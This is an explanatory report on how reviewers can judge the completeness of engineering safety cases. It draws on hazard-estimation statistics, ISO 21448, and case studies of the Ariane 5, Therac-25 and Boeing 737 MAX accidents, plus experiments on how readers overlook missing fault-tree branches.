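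Sulaman and colleagues concluded that STPA and FMEA give similar results. The two methods found similar numbers of hazards, but 17 of the 30 hazards appear on only one list. The overlap is approximate, because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards.

Separate teams at VTT, a Finnish research centre, applied STPA and a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to driverless container carriers in a port. In a HAZOP, a team works through the design with guide words such as "more", "less", "early" and "late", and asks what each deviation could cause. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two methods led to mostly similar scenarios. The main difference was that STPA can find accidents that happen while everything works as designed. HAZOP gives little help with these because it looks for departures from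 the intended design.

MacGregor compared HAZOP with a rival method in which analysts work through a plant in the order that material flows through it. At a heavy oil facility, the HAZOP team listed 58 distinct causes of trouble, while the rival method produced 93. At a gas well, the figures were 67 and 119. MacGregor promotes the rival method, and analysts can raise a count of causes by splitting one into several, just as they can with hazards. Even so, the HAZOP teams found problems that were missing from the longer lists, including maintenance concerns that only people who worked at the site could have known about.

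A reviewer can also quickly check whether the entries in a log become sparser towards the end, and should ask why if they do. In the heavy oil review, the HAZOP team listed 96% as many causes as the rival method in the first section of the plant but only 20% as many in the last. MacGregor suspects that the team was tired or short of time. The gas well review showed no such decline.

More time and a newer method help somewhat. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants were 12% more effective with STPA than with FMEA but took 22 minutes longer on average. Compared with fault trees, STPA made them 21% more effective but took an average of 28 minutes longer.

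The most demanding test of a hazard list is to compare it with later accidents. Caseley and colleagues cite work by Suokas in which HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. In one of Suokas's studies, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that a list is complete because it came from a well-known method or a senior analyst.

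### Capture–recapture

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many in a second catch are marked. Two teams that search for hazards independently can use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the total number of hazards.

Suppose one team finds 24 hazards and the other finds 20, with 12 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it probably finds about half of all hazards. If its 20 are half of the total, there are about 40. In general, if the teams find n1 and n2 hazards with m in common, the estimated total is

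n1 × n2 / m = 24 × 20 / 12 = 40.

Between them, the teams have found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different hazards, so about eight remain unseen. For the collision avoidance system, the same formula gives 22 × 21 / 13, or about 35.5, which suggests that five or six hazards are on neither list.

Caseley and colleagues used this method on the two military contractors. An independent safety auditor matched the logs midway through the assessment, and a second auditor did so at the end without seeing the first auditor's result. The midway figures here leave out some optional features that the customer later dropped.

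| | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|
| First contractor's hazards | 45 | 40 |
| Second contractor's hazards | 33 | 41 |
| In common | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated unseen | 11.5 | 0.9 |

By the end, less than one hazard appeared to be missing. But both contractors had used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. If both checklists omitted the same hazard, it could easily be missing from both logs, and the formula would not reveal it.

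Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, and so do hazards that are unusually easy to find. In the example with 24 and 20 hazards, suppose ten of the 12 common hazards are so obvious that any team would list them. Without those ten, the teams found 14 and 10 hazards, with only two in common. That gives 14 × 10 / 2 = 70 less obvious hazards and a total of 80. The estimated number of unseen hazards rises from eight to 48.

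The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on the electrics and the other on moving parts, their findings will overlap little even if together they have found nearly everything. Mistakes in matching also affect the estimate. If an auditor decides that two of the 12 matches are really different hazards, the estimate of unseen hazards rises from eight to 14. Software engineers have used the method to estimate undiscovered faults in programs, and *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* describes extreme over- and underestimates as a known weakness.

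A large estimate of missed hazards is a good reason to keep searching, once the reviewer has checked that the teams were looking at the same things. A small estimate is weak evidence that the search is complete, especially if the teams had similar training and used the same method. Teams that use different methods are less likely to miss the same hazards.

### Good–Turing estimation

Capture–recapture estimates how many hazards are missing, but those may be too rare to matter. The Good–Turing method instead estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) traces the idea to the work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing on German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War.

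Suppose a trial produces 200 dangerous incidents and engineers sort them by type. If ten types have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next incident is of a new type is about 10 in 200, or 5%. This is because an incident picked at random from the 200 has a chance of exactly 10 in 200 of being a type that doesn't appear among the other 199.

The method needs observations from actual or realistic use. It would be meaningless for a hazard log, because each hazard normally appears there only once, so the estimate would be 100%.

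*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for developers who need to decide when to stop testing. If a developer checks an ordinary estimate every day and stops at the first low figure, that figure may be low only by chance. Li and colleagues worked out an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

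Researchers drew at random from about 5,000 recorded sessions in which AI agents wrote software, with failures sorted into 538 categories. They stopped when they could say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one session in ten would bring a new kind of failure. This took about 3,000 sessions on average. One in ten is a loose standard for a dangerous system. To get below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, a developer would need at least about 30,000 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure.

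Good–Turing estimates can be wrong if the observations are not independent. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) gives a mathematical example that also applies to incident reports. Suppose every incident is of a new type and generates two to five reports, 3.5 on average. Almost no type then appears only once, so the estimate is close to zero, even though about 29% of reports (1 in 3.5) are the first of a new type. Engineers can avoid this error by counting incidents instead of reports.

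The denominator problem arises here too, because somebody has to decide what counts as a new type. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) measure how much of a system's use falls in situations with too few examples in the data. They sorted 1,533 short recordings of people's movements into 14 activities, then into 44 situations by adding sensor tilt, and then into 78 by adding movement intensity. The share of use with too few examples rose as the categories became finer, although the recordings stayed the same. With even finer categories, about 95% of use fell in situations with fewer than five examples.

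Shared blind spots affect this method as well. If testers never drive in snow, hazards that arise only in snow will not appear even once. The same happens if whoever labels the results always overlooks one kind of failure. Li and colleagues allow developers to use an automatic labeller, but only if every real failure has some chance of receiving a reliable check. In their trial, one version of this approach cut reliable checks from about 3,000 to 900 but required about 9,000 sessions instead of 3,000.

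Finally, the estimate does not account for severity. A 5% chance of something new could mean something that scratches the paintwork or something that kills somebody.

### Unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

The car industry has a standard that deals directly with unlisted hazards. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448; ISO, 2022) covers cars that behave dangerously although nothing has broken. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a motorway.

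The standard sorts scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Developers evaluate the known hazardous scenarios one by one and change the design where necessary. For the unknown ones, they must show that the remaining risk "meets the acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence" (quoted in Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*). According to the standard, the size of a group reflects the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, so developers cannot meet this requirement just by showing that few unknown scenarios remain.

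An acceptance criterion might be a maximum accident rate per kilometre, based on traffic statistics. The developer turns it into a test target, such as a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Suppose the limit for unknown scenarios is one dangerous event per million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit, the developer needs about 3 million kilometres of representative driving if no such event occurs, or about 4.7 million if one does.

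Measuring by kilometres driven avoids the denominator problem, because the number of kilometres stays the same however anyone divides up the hazards. The method's reliability depends on whether the driving is representative, and it becomes impractical for very rare accidents.

The standard leaves much of the work to the developer. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but does not give the number or likelihood of hazardous scenarios. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises the standard's initial risk evaluation for leaving out exposure, which is how often a car gets into the situation being evaluated. The standard also excludes cyberattacks and ordinary equipment faults, so a car that meets it still needs separate evidence about both.

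Developers must also plan how to monitor cars after release. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) says this includes checking whether the estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. A developer who estimated one dangerous event per million kilometres and then sees five in the first million has strong evidence that the estimate was wrong. ISO is preparing a second edition, which was still a working draft in July 2026.

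### Choosing a measure

The measures answer different questions, so a reviewer should first decide which question matters:

| Measure | What a reviewer can use it for |
|---|---|
| Share of hazards closed, on a fixed list | Following the progress of one project |
| Grade of evidence for each hazard | Finding the weakest parts of the argument |
| Share of scenarios tested | Finding untested conditions within a stated set |
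| Capture–recapture | Deciding whether to search for more hazards |
| Good–Turing | Deciding whether to test for longer |
| Rate of dangerous events in representative use | Estimating the total risk, if events are common enough to observe |

Only the last measure is directly relevant to a claim about the whole system, but a new machine has not run long enough to show that fatal accidents are rare. A reviewer can use the other measures to find reasons to withhold approval or ask for more work, but a high score on any of them would not show that the machine meets its limit.

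## Whether the reasons for leaving a hazard out hold up

A reviewer who cannot measure how much of the danger a safety case covers can still examine the reason given for each omission. Some of these reasons are sound, but others have turned out to be wrong even though competent engineers agreed on them. Before the accidents involving the Ariane 5 rocket, the Therac-25 radiation machine and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, engineers had considered the kind of failure that later occurred and set it aside for a stated reason.

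### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. It broke up less than 40 seconds after its main engine started, destroying four scientific satellites worth more than $500 million, according to Tim Furniss of FlightGlobal.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a number too large for the software to convert. Two identical computers, one active and one on standby, measured the rocket's movements. Each converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. When the value passed that limit, the standby computer shut down, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

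Engineers had checked every operation that could cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They left the other three unprotected because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

For the variable that failed, this was true on Ariane 4, which used nearly the same computer and software. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. If the variable rises in proportion to velocity, the margin on Ariane 4 had to be at least fivefold to cover Ariane 5. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the computer's specification. Even on Ariane 4, the engineers had not fully understood what values the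 variable could take after lift-off, so their decision was right for that rocket partly by luck.

The calculation that failed aligned the instruments before launch and was useless in flight. Ariane 4 kept it running for a while so that staff could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

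A reviewer could have asked what value the variable would reach on Ariane 5's planned trajectory, and engineers could have found out on the ground by feeding simulated flight signals into the computer. But the reviewer would first have had to know about the decision. The source code contained no justification for it, and the volume of project documents hid it from outsiders, though not by design. The project had also decided in 1992 to leave the real computers out of its full flight simulations, partly because it considered them already qualified.

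Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, treats the accident as a system engineering problem, whereas the Board emphasised errors in the software's specification and design. On either reading, the engineers' reason for leaving the hazard out depended on how the rocket flew, so nobody could have judged it from the software alone.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Only 11 of the machines were in use. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and government files. Nobody officially investigated the accidents, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, so the record is incomplete.

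The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 using a fault tree. AECL left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It also assumed that software does not wear out, and that computer errors come from faulty hardware or random disturbances such as alpha particles. Software does not wear out, but this doesn't justify leaving out programming errors, which are present from the first day.

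The fault tree still gave a probability of 1 in 100 billion for "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 in a billion for "Computer selects wrong mode". AECL justified neither number. The analysis apparently covered only hardware failures, but a reader could easily have concluded that it covered every way the computer might select the wrong energy or mode.

The testing could not have supported such low numbers. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a dangerous error would show with 95% confidence only that such errors happen less than about once in 900 hours. If the figure of 4 in a billion was a rate per hour, confirming it by testing alone would take about 750 million hours.

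AECL had also made software errors more dangerous. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which could block an unsafe beam whatever the computer did. AECL did not duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software, some of it from the older machines. After the accidents, investigators found related software faults in the Therac-20, where the interlocks had prevented injuries.

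A reviewer would only have needed to ask what would stop an overdose if the program was wrong, not to find the programming errors.

AECL should have reconsidered its original view after the first accidents, but it did not. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it suspected a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch mechanism and claimed to have made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. A consultant and the Canadian regulator both called for an independent check on the position of the turntable that held the beam equipment, but AECL did not install one at the time. In February 1986, AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible. Two patients in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses in the next two months.

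AECL eventually took a better approach. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a later assessment treated any combination of software faults as a single event. If software started the problem, the analysts assumed it would do nothing to limit the harm. Like a bounding analysis, this doesn't require knowing which errors the program contains. AECL also added a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after one dangerous pulse, which Leveson and Turner describe as independent protection against many hardware and software faults.

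Coding errors like those in the Therac-25 are an unusual cause of accidents. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the software's requirements, such as overlooking a condition it would meet. The 737 MAX accidents came from mistakes of this kind.

### Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal part of the tail, to push the nose down.

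Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It rated this hazard "major" in normal flight, the second-lowest of four classes, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator.

This rating determined how much analysis the hazard required. KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, explained in its final report that a "major" rating did not require a fault tree or a detailed analysis of each component's failures. Either could have drawn attention to the system's dependence on a single sensor. The rating also did not require Boeing to use a second sensor. Boeing had therefore listed the hazard but screened it out of the most useful analysis.

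The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily notice the movement, counteract it without exceptional skill and immediately relieve the force on the controls. The NTSB reports that Boeing used these assumptions for all its models and that they were consistent with official guidance. Boeing tested them in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the failed sensor. On the real flights, that sensor also set off a vibrating stall warning and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had several apparent problems to deal with at once.

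The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, later commissioned a review by experts from nine countries and the European Union. Their report, JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. The reviewers found no studies to support the official guidance behind these times. According to Malaysiakini, the Indonesian report put the response time at about eight seconds for both the crew that crashed and the crew that had flown the same aircraft the evening before.

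The response time became more important when Boeing changed the design. It originally let MCAS move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that this caused much more movement than the original safety assessment had specified. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second. If that speed was the same under both limits, one activation would move it this far:

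| Time before the pilot responds | Limit of 0.6 degrees | Limit of 2.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 8 seconds | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 | 2.5 |

With the lower limit, MCAS would stop after about two seconds, so a slow response would not increase the movement. With the higher limit, a pilot who took eight seconds would face twice as much movement as one who took four. MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the pilot's last correction, and it did so more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight. Boeing had concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed pilots would fully correct each of them.

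The accounts differ on how carefully Boeing reconsidered the rating. Boeing told the NTSB that after it decided to revise MCAS in March 2016, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a simulator and the rating did not change. KNKT found that the simulator tests had never included movement to the full 2.5 degrees. JATR found no documented safety analysis of any MCAS software later than the version designed only for high speeds. Boeing had considered high speed the critical case, so it did not update the assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds.

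Boeing also relied on a worst case that was too narrow. It analyzed the loss of one sensor combined with a false reading from the other. This combination was already catastrophic, so Boeing did not repeat the analysis after it added MCAS. But with MCAS, a false reading from one sensor alone could also be catastrophic, and that failure is much more likely. If, for example, each sensor fails on one flight in 100,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on the same flight only once in 10 billion flights. Showing that the double failure is rare enough therefore does not show that the single failure is rare enough.

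Another of Boeing's numbers, 1 in 1,000, came from guidance that JATR thought was meant for choosing flight tests. Boeing used it as the chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight envelope, its permitted range of speeds and manoeuvres. A failure that Boeing rated "hazardous" had to have a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. Because Boeing multiplied the system's failure probability by 1 in 1,000, the system itself needed a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10,000.

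FAA reviewers had little chance to question this reasoning. Boeing gave them a summary of the hazard assessment and kept important assumptions in internal documents. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports that the safety assessment Boeing submitted left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. According to Courthouse News, FAA staff involved in flight tests knew that Boeing had revised MCAS, but certification engineers said they were unaware of the change.

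The rules for updated aircraft also left the sensor out of the review. They required a review only of each change and the areas it affected. The sensor was the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect it, although it could trigger MCAS. JATR members recommended extending reviews to areas that affect a change. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* (2021) made a related recommendation to update the rule, and the OIG's website still lists that recommendation as open.

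A reviewer who knew about the sensor could have asked what else would happen in the cockpit when it failed, and whether Boeing had timed ordinary pilots' responses under those conditions.

### Reasons carried over from an older system

In all three cases, engineers relied on something that had worked before, but it had worked partly because of a condition that their reason for leaving out the hazard did not mention. The unprotected variable was harmless because Ariane 4 gained horizontal velocity slowly. Faults in the Therac software were harmless while hardware interlocks were in place. Slow reactions to MCAS mattered less while it could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees. When the condition changed, the engineers had no written reminder that their reason depended on it.

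Nothing reliably made them look again, either. The Ariane partners treated earlier use as evidence that the equipment was qualified, and AECL dismissed reports of injuries because it believed that overdoses were impossible. Boeing did reconsider its rating, but it made much the same assumptions about pilots. New information can undermine a reason even if the system stays the same. The burst duct on another Nimrod and the higher tsunami estimate for Fukushima should have cast doubt on the reasons in those cases.

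The reasons were also hard to find. Someone who read only the main safety claim would not have learned that it depended on a rocket's trajectory, a program without serious errors or a four-second response.

### Testing a reason

Suppose again that H5 in the ten-hazard example can occur only in the rain. The author leaves it out because "the machine is used indoors". A reviewer can test this reason with five questions:

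- **What exactly has to be true?** The author needs the machine to stay dry. Indoor use does not guarantee that if the roof leaks or cleaners hose down the floor.
- **What is the evidence for this machine in its present use?** Ten dry years with an older model are weak evidence if customers install the new one in different places.
- **What change would make the reason false, and who would notice?** A customer might move the machine to an open loading bay. The log should say that a change of site reopens H5, and somebody has to be responsible for reporting one.
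- **What happens if the reason is false?** If a waterproof guard would still stop the machine, a modest reason may be enough. If water would disable the guard too, the author needs a much stronger one.
- **Where is the reason written down?** The claim about the whole system should include the words "when used indoors", so that nobody can rely on the claim without seeing the condition.

The question about consequences is the most useful one when there are many omissions and little time. In each of the three systems, one wrong assumption could lead to disaster because no independent protection remained. Both of Ariane's computers ran the same software, the Therac-25 lacked some of its predecessor's interlocks, and MCAS used one sensor. A reviewer could have found these weaknesses without knowing whether the assumptions were wrong.

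The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended that outsiders take part in reviews and consider the substance of the arguments, not just check that somebody has verified them. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* also calls for identifying all the implicit assumptions in the software and its justification documents. This is a lot of work, and it is much easier to choose the right question after an accident. The Board acknowledged that reviewers on such a project successfully deal with thousands of problems, and that an error like this one is not easy to spot.

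### A record selected by accidents

These cases show how a reason for leaving out a hazard can fail, but they don't establish how often that happens. Systems also operated safely after the same decisions. Ariane 4 flew with the unprotected variable, and the two other unprotected variables played no part in the loss of Ariane 5. The Therac-20 injured nobody despite its software faults. Boeing made the same assumptions about pilots on its other models, and JATR put the worldwide rate of fatal airliner crashes at about one in 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years.

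One also cannot tell from three accidents whether inherited reasons are worse than others. Suppose that 90% of omissions rest on an inherited assumption. Even if these omissions are no more dangerous than the rest, there is a 73% chance that three randomly chosen accidents would all involve one (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the share is only 30%, the chance falls to about 3%, and three such accidents would be much stronger evidence that inherited reasons are worse. Engineers reuse so much of their earlier work that the true share could well be high.

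When the outcome is safe, people can also fail to notice that a reason for leaving a hazard out no longer holds. The evening before the Indonesian crash, the same aircraft had the same sensor fault, and MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down. The crew switched off the stabilizer's electric motor and landed safely. KNKT found that the crew's report left out important details and that the airline did not treat the flight as a serious incident. Problems with medical devices were also underreported. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study that found the regulator learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

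A better study would start with a set of old safety cases, chosen without regard to what happened later. Researchers would list every omitted hazard, record the reason for omitting it, and check that reason against the system's later design changes and operating records. They could then calculate what share of the reasons had failed and test whether inherited reasons failed more often. The examination of American nuclear plants in the 1990s partly followed this design, since owners had to look at hazards such as fire whether or not their plant had ever had a fire. But it estimated the size of the risks and did not check the reasons for having left the hazards out.

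Researchers could do such a study without waiting for accidents, because a reason can fail long before anyone gets hurt. If they checked a random sample of 300 omissions and found every reason still held, they could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the reasons in that set of safety cases had failed. They could infer less about a new technology from a sample of established industries, because engineers working on the new technology have had less time to learn which conditions matter.

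## Whether reviewers notice what is missing

A reviewer can question why a hazard was left out only if somebody notices that it is missing. In experiments where psychologists removed whole categories of failure from a diagram, readers allowed for only a fraction of what was gone. Experts did better than novices but still allowed for far too little. There is less evidence about people who review real safety cases, but in one comparison, two careful reviewers of the same documents noticed mostly different problems.

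### A fault tree for a car that will not start

The best-known experiment comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted in 2012). *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later paper on how people judge risk, summarises it. The three psychologists showed college students a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start. The six main branches of the full tree were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh category, "All Other Problems", covered everything else. The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start and divided them among the categories.

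A group of 93 students saw the full tree, and two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. The instructions told everyone that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

The full-tree group put 7.8% of the delays under "All Other Problems" and 39% under starting, ignition and mischief. If the students whose tree lacked those three branches had allowed for them, they would have put 46.8% under "All Other Problems", but they put only 14% there. The experimenters later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

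| Readers of a shortened tree | Missing branches | "All Other Problems" should be | Actual answer | Share of the missing problems moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches that remained. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43% among the students who saw the first shortened tree.

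Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students were. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing problems, while the students who saw the same tree moved 16%. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree for comparison, and the mechanics with the shortened tree still overlooked more than half of the missing problems.

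The "should be" figures come from the people who saw the full tree, not from breakdown records, so the experiment shows that the groups' answers were inconsistent but not which group was closer to the truth. A long list can also mislead. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely hazard makes it easier to imagine, which can make it seem more likely regardless of the evidence.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely. This result matters more for a partial argument, because the reviewer has to judge the total risk. If the ten-hazard safety case described only H1 to H4, its readers might well think the machine was safer than readers who saw all ten entries would, although neither group would know how large the other six risks were.

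How an author groups the hazards can have a similar effect. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. An author who writes "remaining hazards" on one line instead of listing H5 to H10 separately may therefore make the gap look smaller without hiding anything.

### Why readers underestimate what is missing

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

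- **Availability.** Readers do not think of the missing causes, because nothing on the page reminds them.
- **Ambiguity.** Readers think of a missing cause but put it under a branch they can see. Somebody might count a corroded cable as a battery problem, for instance.
- **Credibility.** Readers assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

Russo and Kolzow separated these three explanations by varying how credible the tree's cover story was, and by observing separately which causes people came up with and how people sorted those causes. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse when the categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the underestimation, even though people had clear ideas of what a credible tree should look like.

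This suggests that telling reviewers to trust the author less may not help much. A suspicious reviewer who cannot think of a power failure will still not notice that it is missing from the list. The result is less certain for real reviews, where the author may be a respected company that the reviewer has dealt with for years.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports later experiments in which people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not fully adjust for the missing branches. When people had to think of causes themselves, those asked for more causes gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than those asked for fewer. They found the longer task harder, and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there was not much left to find. In further experiments, this feeling of difficulty influenced people who knew little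 about the subject, while more knowledgeable people relied on the causes they had recalled.

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* offers a different explanation. People may start by giving every listed category an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. Five studies support this, and the last found the bias even among top experts in decision analysis. In the ten-hazard example, a reviewer who does this would start by giving H5 to H10 60% of the risk if the log lists all ten hazards separately, but only 20% if the author has merged those six into one entry.

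However, a tendency towards equal shares cannot fully explain the car experiment. The shortened trees had four categories, so equal shares would have put 25% under "All Other Problems". All three groups put less than 25% there, although the answers from the full tree suggest the figure should have been much higher. Presumably some readers had not thought of the missing causes.

Reviewers also cannot rely on feeling sure that they have thought of everything. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges contained it.

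### Two reviewers and three real safety cases

Reviewers of a safety case have more time than the students had, and their job is to find problems. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) reports how two of its researchers performed as reviewers. They independently read three published safety cases and marked any reasoning they considered faulty, then compared notes and agreed on a final list.

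The first safety case was for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace. The second was for a radioactive waste store in Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. The third was a preliminary case for managing Europe's airspace as a whole.

| Safety case | Pages reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 9 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
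| Opalinus Clay | 22 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 33 | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Each reviewer found about 60% of the 45 problems on the combined list, but they had only eight in common. Part of the disagreement comes from how they took notes. The first safety case repeated one bad inference many times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few while reviewer B marked every instance. But even without that type of fallacy, the first safety case has 13 problems, and the reviewers agreed on none of them.

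Only one of the two reviewers noticed each of the five cases of "omission of key evidence" in the final list. One omission was in the Opalinus Clay safety case, where experts had chosen which uncertain scenarios to analyse. The text did not mention any scenarios they had considered and rejected, so a reader could not judge whether the choice was reasonable.

Both reviewers noticed one important gap. The whole-airspace study gave two arguments for safety, and neither covered what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next region. Greenwell and colleagues classed this as two fallacies of composition, inferring that a whole is safe because its parts are. If we also count these as omissions, both reviewers noticed two of the seven.

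This small study has clear limits. The reviewers expected to find fallacies, were not experts on airspace or nuclear waste, and judged the reasoning without asking whether the systems were safe. A controller might have spotted the handover problem immediately but missed the faulty logic elsewhere. Still, adding reviewer B's findings to reviewer A's raised the number of problems found from 27 to 45, which is a good reason to have two people read a safety case separately before they discuss it.

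Greenwell and colleagues then listed 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for. One of them, "arguing from ignorance", often appears in claims that a hazard list is complete. An author commits it by concluding that no other hazards threaten the system because there is no evidence of any. That conclusion is legitimate if the author can point to a thorough search that found none. The researchers planned controlled trials in which students and engineers would review arguments with and without the list, but their paper has no results on whether it helps.

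### Methods for reviewing an argument

Tim Kelly, who described the "apologetic safety case", also proposed a four-step review. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks that its structure makes sense, checks that the author has written down enough to judge it, and then tries to defeat it. This order keeps reviewers from attacking an argument the author never made, which often wastes time. But the first three steps focus the reviewer on what is in the document, so the reviewer has to notice an omitted hazard in the last step.

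British engineering institutions support a working group on independent safety assessors (ISAs), who judge a safety case on behalf of a client. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) tells assessors to look harder if the safety case is likely to contain serious errors or if the system could do a lot of harm. They must not base the depth of their review on the risk stated in the safety case. An author who has overlooked a major hazard will claim a low risk, and a light review could then miss the mistake. In the ten-hazard example, the total of 4 in 100,000 for H1 to H4 is therefore no reason to review the safety case less carefully.

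The guidance also warns that a team that has built many systems of one type may be complacent, though a team new to that type may make mistakes from unfamiliarity. Heavy use of older components is another warning sign, because the team may not fully understand how they behave.

An assessor must decide how many strands of the argument to examine and how far to follow each one towards the evidence. QinetiQ approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports, which is the extreme case of too little depth. For the ten-hazard system, an assessor who read every goal but none of the evidence would see that G5 to G10 are undeveloped, but could easily miss that the alarm for H2 needs a working power supply. An assessor who studied the tests for H1 in detail and skipped the rest would miss both problems. Neither approach would help an assessor find an eleventh hazard that the author never wrote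 down.

The ISA Working Group suggests that assessors talk to the client before they start, so that they understand the key points from the client's viewpoint. This is sensible if the aim is to understand the argument, but the experiments suggest that assessors will tend to think in the client's categories afterwards.

Reviewers could avoid this by listing the hazards themselves before they meet the client or open the safety case. Each reviewer would get a description of the machine, its setting and past accidents with similar machines, and would write a list alone. The reviewers would then combine their lists, compare the result with the hazard log, and ask the author about any hazard missing from the log.

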